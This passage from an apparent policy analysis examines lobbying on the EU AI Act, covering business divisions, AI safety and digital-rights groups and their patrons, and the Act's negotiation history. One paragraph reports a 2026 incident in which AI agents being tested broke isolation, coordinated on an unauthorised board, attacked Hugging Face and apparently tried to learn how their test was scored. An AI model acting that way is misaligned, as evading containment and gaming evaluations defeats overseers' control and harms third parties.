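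Companies have become more openly critical as the rules have become more specific. A company that wanted some regulation in 2020 can still want less than the EU has today. Tallberg and colleagues mention an open letter of June 2023 in which about 150 executives warned that Europe would lose its chance to catch up in technology under Parliament's version of the AI Act. In a paper for Ireland's 2026 presidency of the Council, quoted by LobbyControl, Meta went further and asked for a "complete overhaul of Europe's digital rulebook" and a pause in carrying out laws already adopted.

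Citizen groups have had to defend a law that many of them considered too weak. EDRi spent much of 2025 opposing attempts to loosen the Act and regularly met the MEPs who had negotiated it. It still wants more than the Act provides, including a full ban on biometric mass surveillance and stronger protection for migrants. The AI chapter of its annual report covers facial recognition, policing and environmental harm, but not the duties on the most capable models. A well-established citizen group may therefore be active on AI without lobbying on AI safety.

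The American government has also become more involved. President Trump has repeatedly threatened tariffs in response to EU regulation of American technology companies. In February 2025 Joel Kaplan, a senior Meta lobbyist, said that the company would ask Trump for help when it felt that EU rules discriminated against it. European citizen groups have no comparable ally. Neither the register nor the meeting counts would show how much pressure a company applied through the American government.

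### Where business divides

Companies disagree most about which of them should carry the duties. If a bank uses a general-purpose model to assess loan applications, the law can put the burden on the bank, on the software company that adapted the model, or on the developer that built it. In June 2023 Time magazine reported that OpenAI had lobbied against treating general-purpose systems as high-risk in themselves. Time also reported that Google and Microsoft had earlier argued for putting the strictest duties on companies that apply AI to a high-risk use. A company that applies someone else's model has an interest in putting those duties on the developer, because it cannot easily find out how the developer trained and tested the model.

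Industrial users of AI have the resources to press this point. The EU companies with the most Commission meetings in Emerce's analysis were Airbus, Volkswagen, Total and BMW. Many manufacturers must already follow safety laws for products such as lifts and medical devices, so they have a particular reason to oppose AI rules that repeat the same checks. But industrial users have not consistently pushed for stricter duties on developers. Executives from Siemens, Airbus and Renault signed the 2023 letter, which complained that Parliament wanted to regulate the models themselves too heavily. They may have feared that developers would pass on the cost or keep their best models out of Europe.

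European start-ups also differ in their interests. A start-up that builds its own general-purpose models, such as the French company Mistral, gains from light duties on developers, which Mistral argued for in the 2023 negotiations. But a start-up that builds a medical app on another company's model may gain if the developer has to test the model and share the results. These differences could help explain why technology companies' views on the risks of AI varied more than those of other businesses in the 2020 consultation.

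It is also hard to know who speaks for small companies. SOMO, a Dutch group that investigates multinationals, reports in *Innovation or irrelevance* that Allied for Startups receives money from Amazon, Apple, Google and Microsoft. ACT | The App Association, which says it represents small technology companies, gets most of its funding from Apple. Both groups deny that their sponsors determine their positions, and Allied for Startups points out that start-ups depend on large technology companies for investment.

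SOMO has stronger evidence about the Connected Commerce Council. A lobbying firm ran the council, and Google funded its EU work. Before important votes on the Digital Markets Act, the EU's competition law for the largest online platforms, the council sent MEPs voting recommendations on behalf of a list of small businesses. When journalists contacted the businesses, most did not remember signing. The council replied that it discloses its partnership with Google and helps small businesses take part in policymaking. Sponsorship makes such groups' statements weaker evidence of what start-ups want, though it does not prove that start-ups disagree with the groups.

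Rights holders are the clearest case of companies that want stricter rules. Publishers, record companies and film studios want developers to disclose which works they used for training, because without that information rights holders can't easily demand payment or sue. The AI Act requires developers to publish a summary of their training data. In a study of lobbying success, a publisher that fought for a detailed summary would resemble a citizen group, because it wanted to move policy far from the status quo. Some rights holders also want to do business with developers. The German publisher Axel Springer agreed in December 2023 to license its journalism to OpenAI, and disclosure rules would strengthen a publisher's position in such negotiations.

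These divisions give civil society potential business allies on copyright and on how duties are shared between developers and users. Civil society has less business support on AI safety rules, because publishers gain little from tests for biological weapons risks and companies that use AI models have at times lobbied alongside the developers.

### Whether large developers want rules that burden smaller rivals

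Stigler's theory offers a reason why some large developers might support strict rules. Suppose that testing and documenting models costs €5 million a year whatever the size of the company. That is 0.05% of annual sales for a developer that sells €10 billion a year, but half of annual sales for one that sells €10 million.

Leaders of large developers have called for regulation. Tallberg and colleagues cite Sam Altman of OpenAI, Sundar Pichai of Google and Mustafa Suleyman, a co-founder of DeepMind. In May 2023 Altman proposed to the US Senate that developers be required to hold a licence for the most powerful models, which a start-up might find harder to obtain, but he also said that the rules should not hold back smaller companies. About a month later, Time's report on OpenAI's lobbying in Brussels described the company asking for lighter duties in the EU's AI Act. Those requests are better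 evidence of what OpenAI wanted from the EU than general support for regulation.

The 2020 consultation offers little support for Stigler's theory. Technology companies and associations scored 4.06 on regulatory stringency and other businesses scored 4.22, a difference that could be due to chance. Tallberg and colleagues suggest that technology companies were less worried about AI but wanted similarly strict rules because they valued predictability. If they had hoped to burden their rivals, they should have scored higher than other businesses. But the sample included only about 50 technology organisations and did not separate large companies from small ones, so it cannot settle the question.

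Large companies and the groups they fund often warn that regulation will hurt start-ups and small businesses, which also counts against the claim. Before the Digital Services Act, which regulates online platforms, Google and several industry groups told lawmakers that restricting targeted advertising would harm small firms. A company that wanted rules to burden small rivals would have little reason to publicise the burden.

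The Act's design limits how far its AI safety rules could protect large developers from competition. It presumes that a model is in the most capable category if its training used more than 10²⁵ calculations, which costs far more than most start-ups can afford. The rules are therefore most likely to hurt medium-sized developers that are trying to catch up. The Act also sets lower maximum fines for small companies and lets them use simpler documentation for high-risk systems.

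A rule can still help large companies that opposed it. Google lobbied against the EU's data protection regulation, but a 2023 study by Garrett Johnson, Scott Shriver and Samuel Goldberg found that Google gained from the law at first. In the week after enforcement began in May 2018, websites cut their use of outside technology suppliers by 15% for visitors from the EU. They dropped smaller suppliers more often, so Google's share of the remaining business rose.

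Large developers might likewise gain from the AI Act without having wanted it. A developer that already tests its models might support a general requirement to test but oppose a detailed one that would make it change its tests.

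## Who speaks for the public on AI safety

Pluralists expect people who face the same threat to organise against it eventually. AI safety is a hard case for pluralism because almost everyone faces the threat, the harm may never happen, and there are no past victims to start a movement.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that there is a 1% chance over the next ten years of an AI model helping cause a disaster that kills 100,000 people in the EU, and that a testing duty would halve that chance. The duty would save 500 lives on average, which could easily justify some extra work for a few companies. But it would cut the average resident's risk of dying by only about one in 900,000, so by Olson's logic she has almost no selfish reason to campaign for it.

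Supporters of the duty would also struggle to show that it had worked. The chance of ten years without a disaster would be 99% without the duty and 99.5% with it. A consumer group can tell its donors that it got a dangerous toy withdrawn, but an AI safety group that succeeds completely has no visible result to report. Companies, meanwhile, can show what testing costs them each year.

Truman's account of how groups form fits a polluting factory, which bothers its neighbours a little every day, so they have time to meet and complain. But an AI model that helps someone build a biological weapon might disturb nobody until the attack. People not yet born also have a stake, since some harms could be permanent, but they cannot join a group, donate or vote.

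### How other groups overcame these obstacles

Consumer groups also speak for nearly everyone, but some of them can sell product test results to their members. An AI safety group could publish tests of AI models, but the results would be less useful to the people who paid for them. Someone who reads that a car is unsafe can buy a different one, but using a safer AI model wouldn't protect her from a dangerous one, because the danger comes from what other people do with it or from what the model itself does.

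Environmental groups began with places and animals that people could see, and oil spills and dirty rivers brought them new supporters. Climate change is the closest parallel to AI safety, since in both cases the worst harm lies in the future and would fall partly on people not yet born. But climate campaigners could use temperature records to show that the problem was growing. They could also build on older organisations such as WWF, which had gained members by protecting wildlife long before it worked on the climate. The nearest equivalent for AI safety would be digital-rights or consumer groups taking up the cause.

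Members of patient groups are already ill and know exactly what they want. People harmed by chatbots can organise similarly. The European AI & Society Fund, through which foundations support civil society groups, reports in *18 funding partners pledge €10million to redirect AI* that its grantees won new safety measures for children whose chatbots encouraged them to harm themselves. These children's parents have a specific complaint and can take a company to court. But the remedies they want, such as age checks, may do little to prevent a biological attack or a loss of human control. Harm from existing products can therefore increase support for regulating AI without creating an advocate for AI safety rules.

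### Walker's answer to Olson

If the public will not pay for a group, somebody else might. The political scientist Jack Walker surveyed American membership associations that dealt with national policy, and 564 of them replied in 1980 and 1981. Walker (1983), in *The Origins and Maintenance of Interest Groups in America*, reported that 89% of citizen groups had received outside money to get started, compared with 34% of groups whose members mostly worked in profit-making businesses. The difference persisted after they were established:

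| Share of income in 1980 | Profit-sector groups | Citizen groups |
|---|---|---|
| Dues, publications and conferences | 89% | 47% |
| Gifts from individuals | 1% | 17% |
| Foundations | 0.2% | 13% |
| Government | 1% | 9% |
| Other associations | 0.5% | 4% |
| Investments, sales and other income | 8% | 10% |

Walker called these outside funders patrons. Wealthy individuals were the most willing to risk money on new groups. Of the groups with support from individuals, 42% had received it as start-up money with no other kind of patron involved, compared with 16% for foundations and 13% for government agencies. Olson's selective incentives explained much less. Only about 15% of citizen groups offered their members insurance, for example, and commissions and personal services brought in about 1% of citizen groups' income.

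Walker also found that groups often formed after a law passed rather than before. More than half of the 46 groups for the elderly in his survey were founded after 1965, when Congress created Medicare, the public health insurance program for older Americans. AI safety rules could likewise give rise to groups that defend them. If the law required developers to have outside companies test their models, those companies would have a concentrated interest in keeping the requirement.

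A patron can also withdraw its funding. Students for a Democratic Society, a radical American student group of the 1960s, got most of its income from grants from the car workers' union. When the group's politics moved too far from the union's, the union stopped paying and the group's central staff collapsed almost at once. Walker's survey could reach only groups that still existed in 1980, so it cannot show how many causes never found a patron or lost the one they had.

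His main finding has held up. *Resources and Agendas*, a later work that builds on his research, describes citizen groups as relying disproportionately on individual donors and foundations. Patrons solve Olson's problem, but they also decide which causes get an advocate. A group without paying members has less reason to notice when the public disagrees with it, because it has no members who could stop paying.

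### AI safety groups and their patrons

The Future of Life Institute (FLI), an American non-profit founded in 2014, is probably the best-known AI safety group to have lobbied on the AI Act. NEWS.am, an Armenian news site summarising a Politico report, describes a team of three in Brussels, where FLI opened an office in mid-2021. The Future Society, another American non-profit, had four lobbyists in Brussels in September 2024, equivalent to two full-time, according to LobbyFacts' *The Future Society* (2024). PauseAI, which held its first protest outside Microsoft's Brussels lobbying office in 2023, relies largely on volunteers.

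These are small teams, but FLI as a whole is rich. Future of Life Institute's *Finances* gives its spending in 2025 as $46.2 million. More than half of this went to other organisations as grants. FLI's spending on media and outreach alone, $5.8 million, was about twice the total income of the digital-rights network EDRi:

| | FLI | EDRi |
|---|---|---|
| Spending in 2025 | $46.2 million | €2.4 million |
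| Of which grants to others | $26.7 million | Over €0.2 million |
| Main source of income | One foundation (99%) | Up to 16 foundations (72%) |
| Money from companies | None from large technology companies or AI developers | 17% of income |
| Membership fees | None | 5% of income, including extra donations from members |

The comparison exaggerates FLI's advantage in Brussels. FLI works worldwide, while EDRi has a staff of 20 and can call on member organisations across Europe that have their own budgets. FLI's spending on lobbying is also hard to establish. Its entry in the German parliament's lobbying register (Lobbyregister, *Future of Life Institute*, 2026) names three people who lobby for it in Germany but lists both their working time and the money spent as zero.

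Both groups fit Walker's theory. The Lightcone Foundation provided 99% of FLI's revenue, according to Future of Life Institute's *Financial Statements*. FLI's executive director sits on Lightcone's board, so Lightcone resembles a separate fund more than an outside patron. The money probably came originally from Vitalik Buterin, a founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, who made FLI a very large unconditional gift in 2021. Part of that gift serves as an endowment.

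EDRi received only 2% of its income from individual supporters. Its Dutch member, Bits of Freedom, raised ten times as much from individual donors, €473,542 in 2025 according to preliminary figures in its *Supporters & finances*. Privacy groups can therefore attract some paying supporters, although Bits of Freedom still got more than twice as much from foundations as from individuals.

The two camps' funders also differ in size. The European AI & Society Fund has awarded €13.6 million since 2020 to groups in 27 countries. Its *5 lessons from our grantmaking and field building to take into 2026* (2026) reports that it gave out €2.4 million in 2025 and received 325 proposals for a single grant programme. Coefficient Giving, formerly called Open Philanthropy, is one of the largest funders of work on AI safety. Its *Request for Proposals* for AI policy projects offered grants typically worth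 $200,000 to $2 million a year. A year's funding at the top of that range would equal about 70% of what the European fund distributed in 2025. However, rights groups have other funders, and much of the money for AI safety pays for technical research rather than lobbying.

Foundations can also bring an existing organisation into a new field, as happened slowly with wildlife groups and climate change. The same European fund gave the European Patients' Forum (EPF) money to work on AI in health care, according to EPF's *About the NEF Fund*. A funder who wanted an established European group to work on the most capable AI models could try the same approach.

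### Where the two camps agree and disagree

During the negotiations on the AI Act, researchers best known for work on discrimination and corporate power argued in a policy brief that general-purpose AI carried serious risks and that the Act must not exempt it. More than 50 organisations and individuals supported the brief, according to the Social Science Research Council's MediaWell site. AI safety groups also wanted the Act to cover general-purpose AI, but they worried more about what it might become capable of.

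Both camps also distrust self-assessment by companies. According to a 2025 entry in the German Lobbyregister, FLI asked that the code of practice for general-purpose models require testing by qualified, independent third parties. Rights groups had a similar complaint about high-risk systems. In *Packed with Loopholes*, Day, Iwańska and colleagues (2024) criticised a clause that lets companies decide for themselves that a system on the high-risk list poses no significant risk.

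Their priorities are very different, however. Day and colleagues, who work for three European civil-liberties and civil-society organisations, named five flaws in the AI Act: weak bans on practices such as facial recognition, self-assessment by companies, weak checks on AI's effects on fundamental rights, the exemption for national security, and civil society's limited role in enforcement. None of the five concerned severe harm from the most capable models.

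The camps also tend to see the state differently. Much of the harm that Day and colleagues describe comes from police forces, border agencies and intelligence services. In the German register, FLI describes its main aims there as strengthening the state's capacity to deal with advanced AI and promoting international agreements on military AI. A rights group that expects the state to use AI against protesters may hesitate to support strengthening it. The camps' aims can still overlap, since FLI wants a treaty banning weapons that operate outside meaningful human control, and rights groups object to leaving military and security uses unregulated.

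The deepest disagreement is over how to weigh present harms against future ones. *Focus Attention on Accountability for AI*, by Müller and Spielkamp, sets out the position of AlgorithmWatch, a digital-rights group based in Berlin and Zurich. It criticises effective altruism and longtermism, two schools of thought that influence many AI safety organisations and their funders. Effective altruism tries to use evidence and calculation to do the most good. Longtermism, as the paper defines it, holds that effects on the far future should dominate decisions made today.

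They object mainly to how the risks are calculated. If a calculation counts trillions of future people, even a tiny reduction in the risk of extinction outweighs any harm to people alive now. The probabilities in it are experts' guesses about something that has never happened, but they look as precise as measured frequencies. The method also favours dangers that are easy to model. Müller and Spielkamp suggest that human rights violations could weaken democracy until governments could no longer cooperate against a serious threat. They consider this path to collapse about as plausible as one through uncontrolled AI, though they acknowledge their claim that the method is biased needs more research.

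This is a serious objection to ranking AI safety above everything else, but it is weaker against AI safety rules. The testing duty in the earlier example was worth having because it saved 500 lives within ten years, even without counting anyone born later. Someone who rejects longtermism can still want developers to test for biological risks, and Müller and Spielkamp want "robust guardrails for the uncertain future". They think the two kinds of work could inform each other, but only if AI safety advocates stop treating extinction as more important than everything else.

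Much of the dispute is about officials' attention, because an official who spends a month on biological weapons has less time for facial recognition. But neither camp has shown how much its cause loses when the other's gains, and a requirement to document models could serve both.

### Whether AI safety groups are independent of AI companies

Some critics think that warnings about extinction help the companies that build AI. AlgorithmWatch's *How “existential risk” became the AI industry’s most successful strategy* recalls that Elon Musk and other executives called in March 2023 for a pause in developing new language models, in an open letter organised by FLI. None of these executives paused their own work. AlgorithmWatch argues that such warnings made current harms like discrimination and deepfakes look small and implied that only the makers of AI could control it.

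Companies could have benefited in this way, but if that were the main purpose of AI safety advocacy, we would expect its supporters to have asked for rules that developers found easy to accept. FLI demanded compulsory outside testing, which would have given developers more work and less control. According to NEWS.am's summary, Google and Microsoft lost their arguments with FLI over the AI Act. Time reported that OpenAI lobbied for lighter duties even while its chief executive was warning about the dangers.

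Financial and personal links are easier to document. Musk, who later founded his own AI company, paid for FLI's first research grants. Jaan Tallinn, a Skype founder who has been on FLI's board since it began, led an early investment round in Anthropic. Open Philanthropy gave OpenAI $30 million in 2017, when OpenAI was still a non-profit. People who came to AI safety through these circles may naturally seek technical fixes from the developers and think less about breaking up their power.

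FLI replies that it takes no money from large technology companies, AI companies or governments. It says that Tallinn is one of five directors, all subject to the same conflict-of-interest policy, and that Buterin has no role in its decisions. Ergin's *Vitalik Buterin Outlines Concerns Over FLI’s Shift In Strategy*, an article for a cryptocurrency news site, offers some outside support for the claim about Buterin. It reports that he disagrees with FLI's turn towards political action and would prefer open-source technology for defending against global risks. FLI has carried on despite his objections. His gift was unconditional, so he cannot do to FLI what the car workers' union did to the students.

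That makes FLI independent of its largest donor but not accountable to the public it hopes to protect. The same is true, to a lesser degree, of digital-rights groups. EDRi's corporate donors in 2025 included Vodafone Germany, which gave €250,000, and DuckDuckGo, a search engine that competes with Google. EDRi limits corporate donations to 30% of its budget.

A reader on the Effective Altruism Forum, commenting on *In DC, a new wave of AI lobbyists gains the upper hand*, complained that the article treats industry lobbying as normal and philanthropy as possibly sinister. The complaint is fair about money, because companies spend far more on lobbying. But groups that claim to speak for the public have more to explain, because they have to show whose views they represent, while a company's interests are usually obvious.

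### Who else could speak for the public

Scientists can supply expertise without a lobbying budget. In May 2023 hundreds of AI researchers, including Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, signed a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. The heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed it too. It got attention partly because of who signed it, but it did not mention any law. Scientists also disagree about the risks, many depend on AI companies for jobs or computing power, and few have time to follow successive drafts of a legal text.

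Trade unions have members, money and established contacts with governments. They mostly care about surveillance at work, automated decisions and job losses, which affect their members directly. They may be best able to improve AI safety through AI developers' employees, who could be the first to notice a dangerous model. A union that defends the right to report wrongdoing would help protect the public from severe harms even if it never lobbied on model testing.

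Consumer bodies could help by campaigning for strict liability, which gives a developer a reason to prevent harm, even harm that no regulator has anticipated. But liability works poorly for the largest disasters. A company worth €10 billion cannot pay €100 billion in damages, so the threat of a lawsuit gives it too little reason to prevent an accident on that scale.

Legislators can act for the public without first organising it, as Wilson's policy entrepreneurs did. But they need expert staff, and patrons may provide those too. Müller and Spielkamp describe how a fellowship paid for by Open Philanthropy placed an adviser with the American senator Martin Heinrich in 2022. Heinrich later became one of four senators who led the Senate's work on AI policy. Müller and Spielkamp call the fellowship a direct channel of influence, although Heinrich had helped found the Senate's AI caucus in 2019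 and was an obvious choice to lead that work anyway. An expert at the Project On Government Oversight, an American watchdog, has argued that congressional fellows should not work on subjects in which their funder has a policy interest.

In Brussels, officials may matter more than any of these. Bertuzzi (2026), in *Is effective altruism's catastrophist risk agenda shaping EU AI enforcement?*, reported that many people in the safety unit of the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises general-purpose models, have links to effective altruism, and described their focus on catastrophes as increasingly influential. If so, AI safety may have advocates inside the Commission even where it has few outside. This would fit the argument by Dür and colleagues that diffuse interests do well when the Commission shares their aims. It would also make those interests vulnerable, because a new commissioner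 can reorganise a unit much faster than anyone can rebuild a mass movement. However, an official's links to effective altruism do not show that she applies the law differently from her colleagues.

### Whether AI safety is still a quiet issue

Many people now worry about AI. In October 2026 a survey by the American polling centre AP-NORC found that most US adults thought AI was developing too fast. A 2025 Pew Research Center survey of 25 countries found that about half of adults in each of the United States, Italy and Greece were more concerned than excited about the growing use of AI in daily life.

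These answers do not show what people fear about AI or how much they care about it compared with other issues. Someone who thinks AI is moving too fast may be thinking of her job, her children or her electricity bill. Culpepper's theory requires politicians to expect voters to punish them, but a voter who worries about AI can still choose a party for its housing policy.

The risks of AI also became harder to dismiss as speculation in July 2026, when AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. METR, an independent evaluator of AI models, reported in August that about 1,200 agents meant to be isolated had communicated on an unauthorised message board, and that about 700 had joined the attack. They seem mainly to have been trying to learn how the test was scored. OpenAI called the break-in a "warning shot". In November California sued the company,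 alleging that the attack was a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards.

The incident gave AI safety advocates their first example of many agents acting together outside their developer's control. But the immediate victim was a technology company and most people lost nothing, so the attack is more likely to change the minds of officials and journalists than to produce a mass movement. California's lawsuit shows another way around Olson's problem, since a state can sue on behalf of the public without recruiting any members. In the EU, the break-in came too late to influence negotiations over the AI omnibus, which took effect the same month.

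Patrons can try to turn public concern into political pressure. The news site SpaceWar reported on an $8 million advertising campaign by the Future of Life Institute, "Protect What's Human", aimed at voters in five American states. The campaign could make politicians pay more attention to AI, but advertising works better for promoting a general demand than a specific amendment to a bill.

Most people would probably support independent testing of AI models if a pollster asked. The officials who write the rule have to decide who counts as independent, whether testing must take place before a model's release, how much access the testers get, and what a developer should do if no qualified tester is available. A developer's lawyers can propose wording for each of these points. If the rule lets a company use its own staff when it finds no "suitable" outsider, public support for independent testing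 will not help unless someone notices that word and objects.

This work requires only a few people, but they need to see drafts early and have access to the drafters. In April 2026 civil society groups complained that the Commission had still not set up the AI Act's advisory forum, which should give them a formal role in carrying out the law. According to Statewatch's *Joint letter to challenge the delay and limited transparency*, many discussions took place mainly between the AI Office and national authorities, and contributing to them often required established contacts and a base near Brussels. It also said that many groups faced uncertain funding. Unlike a company, which can keep a specialist on one clause for years, a group with a two-year grant may lose its specialist before officials finish the text.

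Studies of EU lobbying found that business did better on issues where no citizen group was active. AI safety could become a prominent issue while many of the most important clauses in AI legislation still attract little attention, which could favor business. An incident would help safety advocates most on clauses where they already have an amendment ready and know which official to send it to.

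## Who got what in the AI Act, 2020 to 2024

The Commission's proposal for the AI Act, published in April 2021, put no specific duties on developers of general-purpose models. Parliament voted for extensive duties in June 2023, and the law the EU adopted in 2024 contains some of them. The law therefore looks like a loss for developers when compared with the proposal, but a win when compared with Parliament's text.

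Business and civil society also fought over which uses of AI should count as high-risk, and over bans and assessments meant to protect fundamental rights. The text changed as follows:

| Text | General-purpose models | Uses that count as high-risk | Rights assessments and bans |
|---|---|---|---|
| Commission, April 2021 | No specific duties | Every use on a list | No separate rights assessment; police may use live facial recognition in certain cases |
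| Council, December 2022 | Commission to adapt the high-risk rules to them later | Listed uses, unless the system plays only an accessory part in a decision | Wider exemptions for police and national security |
| Parliament, June 2023 | Duties for every developer of a "foundation model" | Listed uses that pose a significant risk | Rights assessment for nearly all high-risk uses; full ban on live facial recognition in public |
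| Final Act, 2024 | Documentation and copyright duties for most developers; safety duties for the most capable models | Listed uses, unless the company finds that an exemption applies | Rights assessment mainly for public services, lenders and insurers; police may use live facial recognition in certain cases |

### What the Commission proposed

Tallberg and colleagues found that in 2020 companies and civil society groups both told the Commission that binding rules were important. They disagreed about who should check compliance, and the Commission's proposal let companies check most high-risk systems themselves. In *The Lobbying Ghost in the Machine*, a report for Corporate Europe Observatory, Schyns (2023) writes that large technology companies had lobbied for this during the drafting, and that industry representatives dominated the expert group that advised the Commission. Business had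 therefore secured an important provision before the public saw a draft. But the Commission also reasoned that few outside auditors yet knew enough about AI, so it might have chosen self-assessment without the lobbying.

Lobbying probably had less to do with the absence of general-purpose models from the proposal, which came out 19 months before ChatGPT. The proposal adapted its checks from EU product safety law, as *Demystifying the Draft EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (2021) explains, and product safety law starts from what a product is for. Officials can classify a program that screens job applicants, but a language model has no single purpose, since it can screen applicants, write poems or answer medical questions. According to Council minutes that Corporate Europe Observatory obtained, the Commission saw no need to define general-purpose AI "as only high-risk use is regulated".

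### The first dispute over general-purpose AI

France, which chaired the Council in the first half of 2022, proposed requirements for general-purpose systems. They were lighter than the high-risk rules, and developers would have checked their own compliance. The Commission now supported including these systems in the Act, but some governments wanted to leave them out.

Developers objected to the French text. Google told the Commission that the text "completely shifts the burden" to developers, and in July 2022 called some of the requirements "difficult or impossible to meet in practice". Microsoft wrote to the Czech government, which chaired the Council after France, that a developer could not meet any of the high-risk requirements without knowing a tool's purpose. In September the American government sent the Czech government a paper raising similar concerns.

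The companies were partly right. If a developer doesn't know that a bank will use its model, it can't check whether the training data represent the bank's loan applicants. But it can test whether the model helps people build weapons, whatever its customers do with it, and customers can't easily correct the developer's training mistakes. So the companies' argument supports giving developers different duties rather than exempting them.

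Companies also tried to recruit smaller firms. In September 2022, BSA | The Software Alliance, which Microsoft created in 1988, circulated a letter urging the EU to reject the general-purpose rules. The head of the European Digital SME Alliance told Schyns that large technology companies had asked some of its members to sign. The SME alliance advised them not to, because exempting developers of general-purpose models would leave more of the duties to small companies that build on those models. Allied for Startups, which several large technology companies sponsor, signed the letter and said that many European start-ups would also have to follow the proposed rules.

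OpenAI first met Commission officials in Brussels in June 2022. Perrigo (2023), in *OpenAI Lobbied the E.U. to Water Down AI Regulation*, the Time article based on documents from the Commission, reports that its three representatives worried that officials would class general-purpose systems as high-risk by default. A Commission source said that they did not explain what good regulation would look like. In September OpenAI sent officials a seven-page paper with more specific requests:

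- Do not treat general-purpose systems such as GPT-3, a forerunner of ChatGPT, as high-risk in themselves.
- Drop an amendment that would make a system high-risk if people could mistake its text or images for human work.
- Exempt minor uses in employment and education, such as drafting job descriptions or exam questions for a person to edit.
- Let developers update a system quickly for safety reasons without waiting for a long official assessment.

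The last request could have served the public as well as OpenAI.

In December 2022 the Council postponed deciding how the high-risk rules would apply to general-purpose AI. Governments agreed, unanimously according to *Taxonomy to Regulation* (2024), that the Commission should study how to adapt the rules and set the details later. Schyns expected Parliament to postpone the decision too, and in February 2023 called this "a win for Big Tech".

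### Parliament's text

By mid-January 2023 MEPs had logged 1,012 meetings on AI. Companies and trade associations accounted for 56% of them and civil society groups for 13%. Google had the most meetings, 28, but the consumer organisation BEUC came second with 18 and EDRi fifth with 11. MEPs from the centre-right European People's Party and the liberal Renew group held 61% of the meetings with industry but only 23% of those with civil society.

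Their amendments divided along similar lines. The Greens and the Left wanted to treat any AI system without a defined use as high-risk. Renew wanted developers of general-purpose systems to meet only the requirements on accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity, while the conservative ECR group wanted to exempt these systems entirely. The meetings may not have caused this difference, because companies may have sought out MEPs who already agreed with them.

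Meanwhile ChatGPT had made general-purpose AI famous. In June 2023 Parliament voted to impose duties on every developer of foundation models, which are powerful models trained on large amounts of data. Developers would have had to assess and reduce risks, including risks to fundamental rights; check their training data for bias; limit the environmental impact of their models; prevent illegal output; and disclose their use of copyrighted material. The postponement that Schyns had expected did not happen, which supports the view that public attention weakens business influence.

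Yet OpenAI got much of what it had asked for. Parliament did not class general-purpose systems as high-risk and left out the amendment on content that looks human-made. Sarah Chander of EDRi told Perrigo, "They got what they asked for." OpenAI said it had supported making foundation models a separate category. Google and Microsoft had also opposed the high-risk label, so we cannot tell how much OpenAI's own paper mattered.

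In May 2023 Sam Altman told reporters that OpenAI might stop operating in Europe if it could not comply with the Act, but he soon said that it had no plans to leave. MEPs still voted for the duties in June. Lindblom's theory allows for such a threat to fail, since OpenAI would have lost a large market by leaving.

### Mistral, Aleph Alpha and three governments

Soon after the vote, about 150 executives published an open letter against Parliament's version of the Act. *Sovereign Large Language Models* (2025), which counts more than 160 signatories, reports that they warned of high compliance costs and disproportionate liability risks. In Social Europe's *Big Tech lobbying is derailing the AI Act*, Bram Vranken of Corporate Europe Observatory names three people who started the letter: the chair of Airbus, a partner in a venture capital fund, and Cédric O, a former French digital minister who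 was by then lobbying for the French start-up Mistral. As a minister in 2022, O had called for more regulation.

Mistral was founded in April 2023 and had only 22 employees, but it had exceptional access to policymakers. According to Corporate Europe Observatory, it met the head of the Commission department responsible for the Act little more than two months after its founding. President Macron invited Mistral and another start-up, Dust, to dinner. Dust's founder, Stanislas Polu, wrote afterwards that he had said something one week and seen "the highest instance of the state" make an announcement based on it the next.

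The German start-up Aleph Alpha had 12 meetings with ministers and state secretaries, including Chancellor Scholz, between June and November 2023. Its founder, Jonas Andrulis, also attended the German cabinet's summer retreat. Aleph Alpha argued in its lobbying papers that the EU should regulate applications of AI but not the models.

France, Germany and Italy took the same position in November. Reuters' *Germany, France and Italy reach agreement on future AI regulation* (2023) describes a joint paper in which they proposed "mandatory self-regulation through codes of conduct" for foundation models. Developers would publish "model cards" explaining each model's capabilities and limits. According to Agence Europe's *France, Germany and Italy unite to oppose rules on foundation models*, the cards would also include the results of bias studies. Companies would face no penalties at first, but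 governments could introduce some later if companies broke the code.

*France, Germany, Italy push for 'mandatory self-regulation' for foundation models* (Euractiv, 2023) quoted a parliamentary official who called the three governments' paper "a declaration of war". AI experts wrote to the German government in protest on 28 November. The next day, Amnesty International urged the three governments not to bow to the industry's claims (ANSA, *France, Germany, Italy must not undermine AI Act*, 2023). Verfassungsblog (2023) dismissed the plan as a declaration of lofty principles with no external check. That was slightly unfair, because the paper suggested a public body that could check the model cards.

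The three countries have almost half the EU's population. Under the Council's voting rules, they needed only one more government to block the whole Act.

### The December 2023 compromise

Parliament and the Council reached a deal after about 36 hours of talks. The deal imposed documentation and copyright duties on all developers of general-purpose models, but safety duties only on those with the most capable models. Parliament gave up its demand that every developer of a foundation model assess risks to fundamental rights. The three governments had to accept binding duties backed by fines.

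The AI Act set lighter rules for open-source models. *Comparative Global AI Regulation* (2024) notes that Macron had openly pressed for such exemptions to help companies like Mistral. LAION, a German non-profit that supports open-source AI, also lobbied on the Act, so the demand for lighter treatment did not come only from business.

The compromise served AI safety better than fundamental rights. Rights groups lost a great deal when it limited risk assessments to the most capable models, because a small model can discriminate against job applicants as easily as a large one. AI safety groups worry most about the most capable models, and the Act requires their developers to report serious incidents, a requirement Parliament had proposed only for high-risk systems.

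Corporate Europe Observatory complained in March 2024 that GPT-4 was the only system above the computing threshold for these duties. Developers have since trained many more models above that threshold, so the same text now covers much more of the industry.

### Which uses count as high-risk

The Commission's proposal classed a system as high-risk if its purpose appeared on a list that included employment and education. Software that drafted job descriptions might therefore have faced the same duties as software that rejected applicants. After OpenAI objected, lawmakers added an exemption for systems that only assist human decisions. Daniel Leufer of Access Now, a digital-rights group, told Perrigo that the change "very much meets the wishes of OpenAI".

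It matters who decides which software is harmless enough to exempt, even though such exemptions can be sensible. Parliament wanted companies claiming the exemption to notify an authority, which would have three months to object. Under the final Act, a company can decide for itself that its system qualifies, for example because it does only a narrow procedural task or improves work that a person has already finished. The company must record its reasons and register the system, and it cannot use the exemption if the system profiles people.

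Business succeeded more clearly here than on the general-purpose rules, because the final test is easier on companies than either the Commission's proposal or Parliament's text. The clause was also technical and probably received little press coverage, which fits the attention view.

### Bans and rights assessments

Pop's *Protecting fundamental rights in the age of AI* reports that more than 120 human rights and civil society groups raised concerns about the 2021 proposal. Parliament's text addressed many of them. It would have required nearly every organisation using a high-risk system to assess the effects on people's rights first. The final Act requires this of public bodies, private companies that provide public services, and companies that use AI to judge creditworthiness or to price life and health insurance. A private employer that uses AI to choose between applicants does not have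 to make this assessment.

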